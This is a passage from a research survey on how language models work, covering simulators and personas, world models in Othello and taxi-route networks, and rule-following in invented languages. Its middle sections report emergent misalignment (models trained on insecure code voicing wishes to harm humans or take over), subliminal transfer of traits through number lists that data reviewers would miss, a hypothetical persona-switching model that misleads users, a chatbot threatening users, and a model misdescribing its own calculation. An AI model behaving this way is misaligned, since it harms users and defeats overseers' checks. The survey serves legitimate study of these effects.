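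The comparison with markets gives a better answer, since nobody expects a price to list the buyers and sellers behind it. But that is a reason to stop calling models libraries. Readers who can't see where a statement came from also lose one of the main ways of checking it. Writers may be worse off too. Farrell and colleagues observe that producers and distributors of information need each other but have opposite interests over its price, and they worry that a few companies owning the models will worsen this conflict.

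### Systems that act

The library comparison fits least well when a product lets a model run programs, search the web and edit files for hours at a time. Shalizi replies that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He denies that it has goals even in the way a thermostat does. But when a computer runs that text as commands, the files change whether or not anything intended it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, while people still set its objectives and limits. The term describes such products better than "library" does, without crediting them with human-like intentions.

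A bureaucracy can also act without being a person, as when a tax office sends out demands and seizes property. Comparing machine learning systems to bureaucracies can therefore account for action, even if comparing them to libraries can't. But Farrell and Shalizi point out that a human official who meets an odd case can use it to rethink what the policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, perhaps with misplaced confidence.

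Changes in training are a bigger problem for the view than tools are. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) sets the view beside the work of Brinkmann and colleagues (2023), who argue that machines also add new material to culture. The standard example is a move in the board game Go by the program AlphaGo, which arrived at the move by playing against itself and estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. AlphaGo isn't a language model, and Yiu and colleagues already accept that some reinforcement-learning systems come closer to seeking truth. But developers now train language models in a partly similar way, by scoring their attempts at mathematics and coding problems. The score comes from checking the answer, not from anything a person wrote about it, so this stage of training looks more like discovering things than passing on what people have written.

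Farrell and colleagues note that even the newest reasoning models regularly start from a dialogue with a user, and that the systems depend on human ratings. Neither point accounts for what a model learns from checked answers. In 2025 they granted that an artificial system could in principle seek the truth as people do, but wrote that all existing ones were very far from doing so. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about motives, but a system can discover something by trial and error without motives of its own.

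## Simulation: a model of the writers behind the text

Farrell, Gopnik and their colleagues think it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as the single character who appears in the chat window. Other researchers agree that there is no such person, but think the character is still the best guide to what a chatbot will do. They argue that a model predicts its pretraining text better if it can infer what sort of person is writing, because what a writer knows and wants affects which words come next. On this view, a model reproduces ways of writing and acting, and can apply them to situations that no training document describes.

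*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an example from a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In the prompt, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Andreas described Pat as a physicist, the model continued that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When he described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the bowling ball to land first, and the text then explained why this was wrong. That continuation had to fit both Pat and a narrator who knows more physics.

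### Working out who is writing

A formula makes the argument more exact. Let $c$ be the text so far, $w$ a possible continuation and $a$ a kind of author. Then

$$p(w\mid c)=\sum_a p(a\mid c)\,p(w\mid a,c)$$

where $p(a\mid c)$ is the probability that an author of that kind wrote the text so far, and $p(w\mid a,c)$ is the probability that such an author would continue with $w$.

Suppose physicists and careless forum posters each write half of all texts about objects falling in a vacuum. The physicists are right 95% of the time and the posters 30%. With no clue to the author, the right answer has a probability of about 63%. If the text opens with "lol pretty sure", which the posters write ten times as often as the physicists, the probability that a physicist is writing drops to 1 in 11, and the probability of the right answer drops to about 36%. A technical opening that physicists use ten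 times as often as the posters raises it to about 89%. So a good predictor will usually give the wrong answer after the careless opening, even though the same weights produce the right one after the technical one.

Real models show a similar effect. Andreas describes results from TruthfulQA, a test of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who thinks carefully and wants to tell the truth, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the model could produce more right answers than it did by default.

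The formula doesn't imply that a model contains anything that stands for an author, since a long list of associations between phrases might give the same probabilities. Andreas tested this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles of ten statements each. Some authors believe the statements on list A, others believe those on list B, and the rest believe everything on both lists, even where the lists contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on the articles and found that a simple program could identify the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal numbers at the fifth token.

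No method could do better if each token was one statement and the lists were equally long and shared no statements. An author who believes everything picks the first five statements from a single list 1 time in 16. Those articles, about 2% of the total, look just like the work of an A or a B author. Andreas could also control the network through the same numbers. When he set its starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote like an A author 89% of the time.

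A network that other researchers trained on 82 million Amazon reviews gave a similar result. One of its internal numbers indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer was pleased, although its training data included no star ratings. Holding that number high or low made the network write favourable or hostile reviews.

Andreas doesn't credit the encyclopedia network as a whole with communicative intent, because its articles contradict one another. This agrees with Bender's modest claim. His evidence counts against the strong parrot claim, because a model that tracks what an author believes uses more than the surface of the text. But he also reports failures. In one, the narrator of the prompt had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but GPT-3 wrote that she had always made it for them in childhood.

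### The simulator and its characters

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds distinguish the simulator from the characters it produces, which they call simulacra. They credit the idea to a writer known as janus. The simulator is a base model plus its decoding procedure and user interface. Developers can turn it into a simple chatbot by starting the input with a description of a helpful assistant and a sample conversation, neither of which the user sees. The model then continues the dialogue as the assistant would.

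Unlike an actor who studies a part in advance, a model doesn't settle on one character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can claim to have thought of one and answer each question consistently with its earlier answers without ever having picked an object. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, a conversation leaves many characters possible, and each new sentence rules some of them out. In the game, a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in hidden notes, which today's reasoning models have room for.

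This distinction affects what people can infer from a bad answer. In February 2023, a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine threatened users and claimed to love them. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the many stories about rejected lovers and rogue machines in the training data. They deny that it revealed what the model was really like, because in their view the simulator has no beliefs or goals and there is no true voice behind the characters. The person on the receiving end may not care, however, and Shanahan and colleagues grant that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once a chatbot can send emails.

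### One character by default

Their account deals with base models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends it to the post-trained models that most people use. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many consistent characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and makes it the default. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the response it contains, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

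This account makes sense of some habits of Claude, the model family that their employer, Anthropic, develops. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. People often write such things, but it is hard to see why a developer would train a model to write them.

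Better evidence comes from measurements inside models. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that has the Assistant at one end, near helpful human professionals. Pushing activations toward the other end seemed to make the models stop identifying as AIs. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent people with an assistant's manner. So post-training seems to select a character that the model could already represent. Marks and colleagues warn that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for their own account look stronger than it is.

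A model can also pick up a character's habits from a description. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had not trained it on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

### Malice learned from code

Models can even acquire dispositions that their training data don't mention. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models to answer coding requests with code containing security holes. The models then began to give toxic answers to unrelated questions, and some expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this effect, called emergent misalignment, was most pronounced in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't arise when the researchers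 fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

Marks and colleagues explain the result by what the code implies about its writer. Someone who slips security holes into a program without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious. Suppose that a model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the Assistant is malicious, and that a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a well-meaning one to write a given piece of insecure code. Three such examples multiply the odds by 8,000, which makes them nearly even. If the user asked for insecure code, both programmers would write it, and the odds would hardly change. Marks and colleagues think that real fine-tuning doesn't update the odds in exactly this way, but later experiments found effects in the predicted direction. When researchers kept the insecure code and changed the prompts to request it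 explicitly, the model no longer became broadly misaligned.

A simpler explanation for that limit is that insecure code is less surprising after a request for it, so training on it may change the weights less. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the whole effect as an erosion of safety training, which wouldn't require a malicious character.

The best evidence for such a character comes from Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening this feature increased the misaligned behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning drew on something the model had learned from such characters. Both explanations may be partly right, since weakening the default character could make it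 easier for others to appear.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A careful reader of the insecure code might at least suspect that its author meant harm. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered, a human reader finds no clue in the training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discarded any continuation that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these continuations. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's animal more frequently than it had before fine-tuning.

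They mostly used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them:

$$W = W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $W_0$ is a table of original weights, $B$ is a table with $r$ columns, $A$ is a table with $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be.

The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. Without this training, the figure was 8.9%. During training, the student's input began with a system prompt, a standing instruction that identified the student as Alibaba's model Qwen.

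| Rank | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

The effect peaks at middling LoRA ranks, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead. It also depends on the prompt. When they trained and tested a student with a prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, it mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers, but in under 1% when they tested it with the Qwen prompt. In experiments with cats and eagles, turning off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Some preferences, such as one for dolphins, didn't transfer at all, and none transferred in the Llama 3.1 model.

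Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of the training settings. They make a good case that this is true of the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its method, so outsiders can't tell whether the same limits apply to those models.

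Subliminal learning is hard to explain with the persona account. A list of random digits gives almost no evidence that its writer likes wolves, so a model that was only inferring an author from the text would learn nothing about wolves from it. The effect seems to arise because the same weights influence both the digits and the choice of animal. Other researchers found that the effect vanished when they excluded from training the tokens on which teacher and student would make different predictions. The digits must carry the preference, since nothing else passes from teacher to student, but nobody could find it by reading them. People who check training data for undesirable traits would notice threats and might notice insecure code, but they would miss a trait passed on through digits.

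### Whether training produces an agent

The claim that the simulator has no goals of its own is most plausible for base models, because pretraining scores each prediction separately and never rewards a model for what happens later. But reinforcement learning can reward whole attempts at a task. Marks and colleagues point out that this kind of training has produced networks that play superhuman chess and Go without learning from human games. Those networks pursue a win without simulating a person, so a system can act towards a goal without having a persona.

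Marks and colleagues describe several views of what happens in a language model. On one view, the model is like an operating system on which characters run, and only the characters have goals. On the opposite view, the model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims. The mask image can mislead because, as Lin insists, post-training changes weights throughout the model. Even so, he too treats models as simulators of discourse. A third possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters.

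Such a mechanism could make a system deceptive without making any character dishonest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate Alice lying, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say that he knows nothing about them, so checking each character's honesty would reveal no problem, even though the system as a whole would be misleading the user.

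A coin-flip experiment counts against the purest form of the simulator view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin. Heads leads to a simple probability problem, and tails to a request for a program for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's, and it produced "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it generally gave a higher probability to the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Pure text prediction would not explain this bias. But the result isn't strong evidence for a shoggoth either, because the Assistant's preferences may have spread to everything the model writes.

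Outside conversations, post-trained models mostly still behave like base models. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file.

Heavier reinforcement learning could change this. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas where it can, because personas already provide a flexible way to pursue goals. They also say that the account didn't become a noticeably worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression from people who work with the models, not a measurement. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the work, leaves open whether post-training adds goals beyond producing plausible text, and whether more post-training makes models less like personas. The account should be least reliable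 for systems trained on tasks unlike anything people have written about, such as running many factories directly from sensor readings.

### Explaining behaviour or renaming it

Calling a model malicious is useful only if the label predicts something beyond the malicious answers that prompted it. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as collections of correlated propensities. This suggests that if two traits go together in human writing, training a model on one should bring out the other. In one experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states. This makes sense if the training shifted the Assistant towards a nineteenth-century writer, and it is hard to explain from the bird names alone. Tice and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in pretraining. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the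 pretraining data produced a worse-behaved assistant, while adding descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect.

But the account can also be used to explain away results that don't fit. When researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and did it badly. If human-like behaviour counts as good acting and everything else as bad acting, no behaviour could count against the account. They do describe one kind of evidence that would: text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, such as messages to readers that a novelist hides in the digits of a character's dialogue. The number lists in subliminal learning carry a preference in much the same way, though nobody hid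 it there, so researchers have to look for its explanation in the weights and not in the character.

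## Learned structure: surface patterns or the rules behind them

The opposite of the strong parrot claim is that a network predicts its data well because it has learned to represent the process that produced them. The best-known defender of this view is Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the standard method for training networks. In a 2023 interview with the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he accepted that language models are only trying to predict the next word, but said that predicting it well requires understanding the sentence.

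For a 1986 experiment, Hinton invented two families, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each and identical family trees. He trained a network on facts such as "Colin's father is James", leaving out four of the 104 facts. The names were arbitrary labels, so the name "Colin" gave no information about his generation or family. Yet after training, some of the network's internal units distinguished the English from the Italians, and others distinguished the generations. These features let the network apply something like a rule (a father is one generation up, in the same family), and it got most of the four omitted facts right.

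Four test questions don't prove much, but the example clarifies the dispute. The network learned only from which names appeared together, as Bender would expect, but it ended up with more than a list of those combinations. The disagreement is over how often large models learn rules this way, and how complete those rules are. Either way, Hinton's "requires" is too strong, as the program that adds without carrying shows.

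### Different networks, similar maps

If networks learn the process behind their data, then networks trained on different data from the same world should learn similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough model of either should recover those events.

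Huh and colleagues tested this on pictures with captions. They found each picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision model and each caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap tended to be greater for language models that predicted text better, although nobody had trained the two kinds of model together. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be complete overlap, and they leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

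Their theoretical argument is also more modest than the name suggests. In an idealised case, a network learns to place two observations $a$ and $b$ close together according to

$$\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If every event left exactly one picture and one sentence, this quantity would be the same for both, and the two networks would arrive at the same map. The "reality" on which they converge is therefore a table of what goes with what. Real captions also leave out most of what is in a picture, and people choose both what to photograph and what to write about, so two networks might agree because they share a bias. The agreement is good evidence that models learn more than the quirks of one kind of data, but it can't show that they have learned the laws behind the events.

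### A board inside a network

The clearest evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4". They did not give it a board, the rules, or any hint that the tokens stood for squares. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, the model proposed an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time.

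The model can't do this just by repeating familiar sequences, because nearly every game soon becomes one that has never been played. Li and colleagues also trained a model on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. It still made legal moves in games that started with that move.

To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from a network's internal numbers, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. A probe that could compute only weighted sums was wrong on about 20% of squares, and a slightly more powerful one was wrong on 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the more powerful kind was wrong on about 26%, so most of the information must have come from training.

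A probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers in the middle of a game until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. The network's proposed moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that its record of the board affects the moves it proposes. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the proposed moves contained an average of 2.68 errors without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce.

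*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reported a simpler arrangement. The network represented squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A probe using only weighted sums could identify these categories with high accuracy, and the researchers could change the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector. The earlier difficulty arose because researchers had been looking for black and white.

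### From Othello to language

An Othello network is trained on one task with unlimited data, but researchers have had similar results from intervening in language models. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas studied models given short texts about, for example, pouring coloured liquids between beakers. A probe could often predict what a beaker held at the end of the text from the model's internal numbers at the mention of that beaker. When the researchers replaced those numbers with the ones from a text in which the beaker had been emptied, the model tended to continue as if the beaker were empty.

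This is nearly the same as the experiment with a key in a coat pocket, on which the strong claim depends. The words about the beaker stayed the same while the internal record of its contents changed, and the continuation matched the changed record. Surface statistics in the narrow sense don't fully explain this behaviour.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question that requires combining two facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The researchers found features for Texas inside the model, although the question didn't contain that word. When they suppressed these features and activated features for California instead, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. In this case,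 the model used both a surface association and an intermediate step at the same time.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can represent some of what produced its data without representing the whole coherently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each consisting of a start, a destination, and a list of turns. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection. By the standards of the Othello work, they seemed to have learned the map.

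Vafa and colleagues then applied a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, a model should accept exactly the same continuations after both. A model that accepts a continuation after one route but rejects it after the other is treating the intersection as two different places. The models trained on efficient journeys often did this. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that best fit a model's outputs, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

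The false map led to failures when streets closed unexpectedly. Closing only 1% of them cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds, while a driver with an accurate map would have taken a detour.

However, the training data explain part of the failure. Efficient journeys contain little information about where a wrong turn leads, and models trained on random routes through the city learned a much better map. Similarly, by Vafa and colleagues' tests, an Othello model trained on random games had learned a coherent representation of the board, while one trained on championship games had not. Random games include odd positions that good players avoid, so a model trained only on good play can perform adequately without learning how to handle them. Most human text resembles the efficient journeys and championship games, because people write for a purpose and seldom describe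 every possibility.

A second experiment replaced streets with planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, this should have been easy, since the force depends only on the masses and the distance:

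$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The predicted forces fitted no such law. A program that searched for the best-fitting formula found a nonsensical one, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. Kepler described the shape of orbits decades before Newton explained it, and a model trained on orbits may likewise have learned only to describe them. Still, the result shows that a network can predict what a process produces without representing the process, and Hinton's argument does not distinguish the two.

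A learned rule may be a collection of shortcuts, which would reconcile these findings. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), an online report on the same kind of Othello network, describes many units that each handle one local situation, such as a move on a particular square next to a particular pattern of discs. Together they produce a nearly correct board. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar for arithmetic. In the models studied, some units respond when an answer falls within a certain range, others when it has a certain remainder, and several of them at once support the right answer.

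Lindsey and colleagues traced how a language model added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated that the answer was near 92, another computed that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. It had learned that explanation from text about addition and was not reporting its own calculation.

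A collection of shortcuts doesn't support the strong claim, since a unit that detects a final 5 for any two numbers ending in 6 and 9 is applying a rule that works for sums that never appeared in the training data. But it isn't enough to support Hinton's position either, because it fails on cases that no shortcut covers. A model with many shortcuts will appear to have learned the general rule until someone tests it on those cases.

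Some philosophers deny that language models have even this much. Kempt and Lavie discuss an argument by Felin and Holweg (2024) that people reason from causal theories, which tell them what to expect before they have any data, while models have only statistics and no map of the world. On this view, a model will confuse two cases that look alike but have different causes. The taxi models fit this description, but the Othello network shows that training on sequences alone can produce a map. The argument therefore works better as a warning about particular models than as a claim about the limits of what models can learn from prediction.

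### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

Human text contains so many patterns that it is hard to find an English task that a language model couldn't have done using a familiar one. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, avoided this problem by inventing languages. They gave models a written description of each language's rules, without any sample answers to the task. They designed the rules so that correct output would look very different from ordinary text, and a model that followed familiar wording would get the answer wrong.

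They ran each task 50 times on each of five models. Two were Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps. The others were OLMo 2, an open model from the makers of Olmo 3; Llama 3, a base model from Meta with 70 billion weights; and an OpenAI model named as GPT-4o in the paper's text but as GPT-4 in its table of models.

The first group of tasks used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". In one version, the researchers listed the pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. In the other, they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A model that only repeats its prompt should have used the pairs equally often in both. In GPT-4o's typical story, the listed pairs rose from 0.2% of all letter pairs in the English version to 57% in the new-language version.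 In OLMo's, they rose from 0.6% to 71%. Llama's outputs showed no reliable difference. The prompts also differed in ways other than the role of the list, and a copying mistake left the English-story task with two wordings instead of three, but neither problem is likely to explain so large a gap.

Another group of tasks required a second, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", after every main verb. A second version of the rule also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how similar the paired verbs were by the cosine between their word vectors. The last group of tasks were translations, which they scored by how many short runs of characters the output shared with a reference translation.

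| Median similarity | Verb pairs, "irrelevant" | Verb pairs, "unrelated" | Translation with letters | Translation with digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

For the verbs, a lower similarity score is better. When the rule only said "irrelevant", every model chose verbs close in meaning, as English normally does. When the rule stated explicitly what was wanted, the similarity fell sharply in all five. The models could evidently act on a relation between meanings, but they needed an explicit request. The similarity scores don't reflect how seldom some models managed the task at all. Llama's 50 attempts at the first rule yielded only 68 usable verb pairs, compared with more than 1,000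 for each of the others, and GPT-4o's total fell from 1,085 to 594 on the second rule.

The translation into digits was the hardest task. The sentences were "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." Among the rules, 0 is a space, 3 is a pronoun, 5 makes a word female, 4 marks possession on pronouns and 6 marks it on other words. A 7 is a male parent, 8 is a cat and 9 is the verb "to be". The 5 also marks the past tense, an exclamation mark means a good feeling, a hash sign means a bad one, and a dash ends the sentence. "Her" is therefore 354, "mother's" is 756, and the answer key is

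354075608095!-3408607095#-

Only Qwen with thinking regularly came close to the key, and only a few of its 50 outputs matched it exactly. That count may understate its success, because several other outputs had 9!5 where the key has 95!, and one of the rules says that the exclamation mark attaches directly to the verb stem. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that their keys aren't necessarily the only right answers.

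In the version with letters, all the models beat random strings by a wide margin. This is a weak comparison, because a model can do that by copying words from the prompt. Some of Llama's outputs repeated the sentence it was meant to translate. In the version with digits, copying doesn't help, because the prompt has "eight" where the answer needs 8, and OLMo's and Llama's typical scores were zero.

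The researchers also checked whether the answers could have come from the training data. They searched eight large collections of text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in passages about embroidery files and email links. They then used a program that continues a text with whatever most often followed the same words in one of these collections. In 12 variants of the translation tasks, it produced a correct piece of the answer only once, and never by a stricter standard. In the narrow sense of the strong claim, language models do exactly what this program does, so its failure where Qwen succeeded is the study's most direct evidence against that claim.

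Zimmerman and colleagues set out to prove that this kind of rule-following exists, for which a few clear successes are enough. They don't claim to have shown reasoning or human-like understanding. Because they looked only at outputs, they can't tell whether a model that failed had misunderstood the rule or had trouble producing such odd text. Some errors hint at trouble producing the text. One run of the verb task gave "togetherqw", as if the ending belonged on any important word, and GPT-4o once put the ending consistently on the wrong verb of each pair. The paper is a preprint, the first of two planned parts, and the models it tested are old by current standards.

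The paper's title overstates what the experiment can show, because "stochastic parrot" also covers the modest claim, and even a perfect translation of the cat sentences would not count against that claim. But a system that can translate into a newly invented language isn't stitching together sequences from its training data.

### Counting combinations

The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora and his colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting combinations of skills. Their test, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), asks a model for a short text on a given topic that shows several randomly chosen language skills, such as metaphor or the ad hominem attack. *Parrots No More*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Arora, reports that models could already combine up to six such skills in 2023. Arora argues that there are too many combinations of five or six skills for most of them to have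 occurred in the training data, so the models must have combined at least some of them for the first time.

The number of combinations isn't enough by itself. From 100 skills, one can choose six in about 1.2 billion ways, and 100 topics would raise this to about 120 billion. Arora puts the training data of a very large model at about 20 trillion words, which is 400 billion passages of 50 words. So there is room for every combination. What matters is how often they would turn up. If each skill appears in a fraction $p$ of passages, independently of the others, and each topic in one passage out of 100, then the expected number of passages with a particular topic and $k$ particular skills is

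$$4\times10^{11}\times\frac{1}{100}\times p^{k}$$

| Skills combined | Expected passages if each skill is in 1 of 100 | Expected passages if each skill is in 1 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,000 | 148,000 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 165 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 5 |

The argument depends on choosing rare skills. A combination of six rare skills is almost certainly missing from the training data, but the data should contain a few examples that combine six fairly common ones. Skills also aren't independent, which makes some combinations more common and others rarer. For example, a sarcastic writer is more likely than most to use an ad hominem attack.

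A new combination might still be a patchwork, with one sentence for each skill. The test limits this by allowing fewer sentences than skills, so at least one sentence must show two or more. "Haphazardly stitching together" is a poor description of a system that can put six prescribed devices into five sentences, though a defender of the strong claim can say that combining familiar devices is still recombination. Skill-Mix shows that models have learned the devices in a form separate from particular examples, but not that they could handle a device nobody had used before.

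Balsinde reports two further arguments from the talk. Models often carry abilities over from one language to another, which is how they acquire most of their ability in languages with little text. Since the words differ, whatever carries over must be more abstract than the words. Arora also says that training a model on its own correct answers would make no sense if models were parrots, yet it improves performance on topics outside the training. The second argument is weaker, because removing bad patterns would help even a system that had learned only surface patterns.

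### When the right answer is an unlikely one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that models' accuracy depends on how common the answer is, which it shouldn't if models learn rules. One of their tasks was to decode a cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when they were likely sentences and only 13% when they were unlikely ones. It also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which people often use on the internet to hide jokes and spoilers, than with other shifts.

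A year later, McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *When a Language Model Is Optimized for Reasoning, Does It Still Show Embers of Autoregression?* (2024). The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely, and it wrote more intermediate steps for the unlikely ones. The rarity of the task itself mattered less than before.

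A system that applied the rule imperfectly would also produce these results, though they seem to favour the view that the model repeats surface patterns. Suppose the correct word is "cot", and the decoding favours it over "cat" by odds of 10 to 1, but "cat" is 30 times as common in such sentences. Combining the two gives odds of 3 to 1 for "cat", so the model will usually be wrong. When the correct word is a common one, the same expectation corrects mistakes in the decoding, as it does for people when they read past a misprint. A score of 13% is also far above what a program without any rule would achieve, because it would almost never guess a whole unlikely sentence correctly.

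The rarity effect does refute the idea that a model which has learned a rule will apply it wherever it holds. More recent evidence comes from the invented languages. Qwen's score on the translation into digits rose from 0.05 to 0.65 when it wrote intermediate steps, although the weights were the same. So the model had what it needed to follow the rules but mostly failed to do so when it answered at once. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck is often which of the things a model has learned governs the output, rather than what it has learned. In an exploratory comparison of seven tasks, whether the answer had to avoid normal English altogether was the best predictor of difficulty, and the number of rules mattered less.

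### Tracing an answer to its documents

Another approach is to ask which training documents an answer depends on. Retraining a model without each document in turn would give the best evidence, but with billions of documents this is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result instead. For a question $q$, an answer $a$ and a training document $d$, the influence is

$$I(d)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a\mid q)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(d)$$

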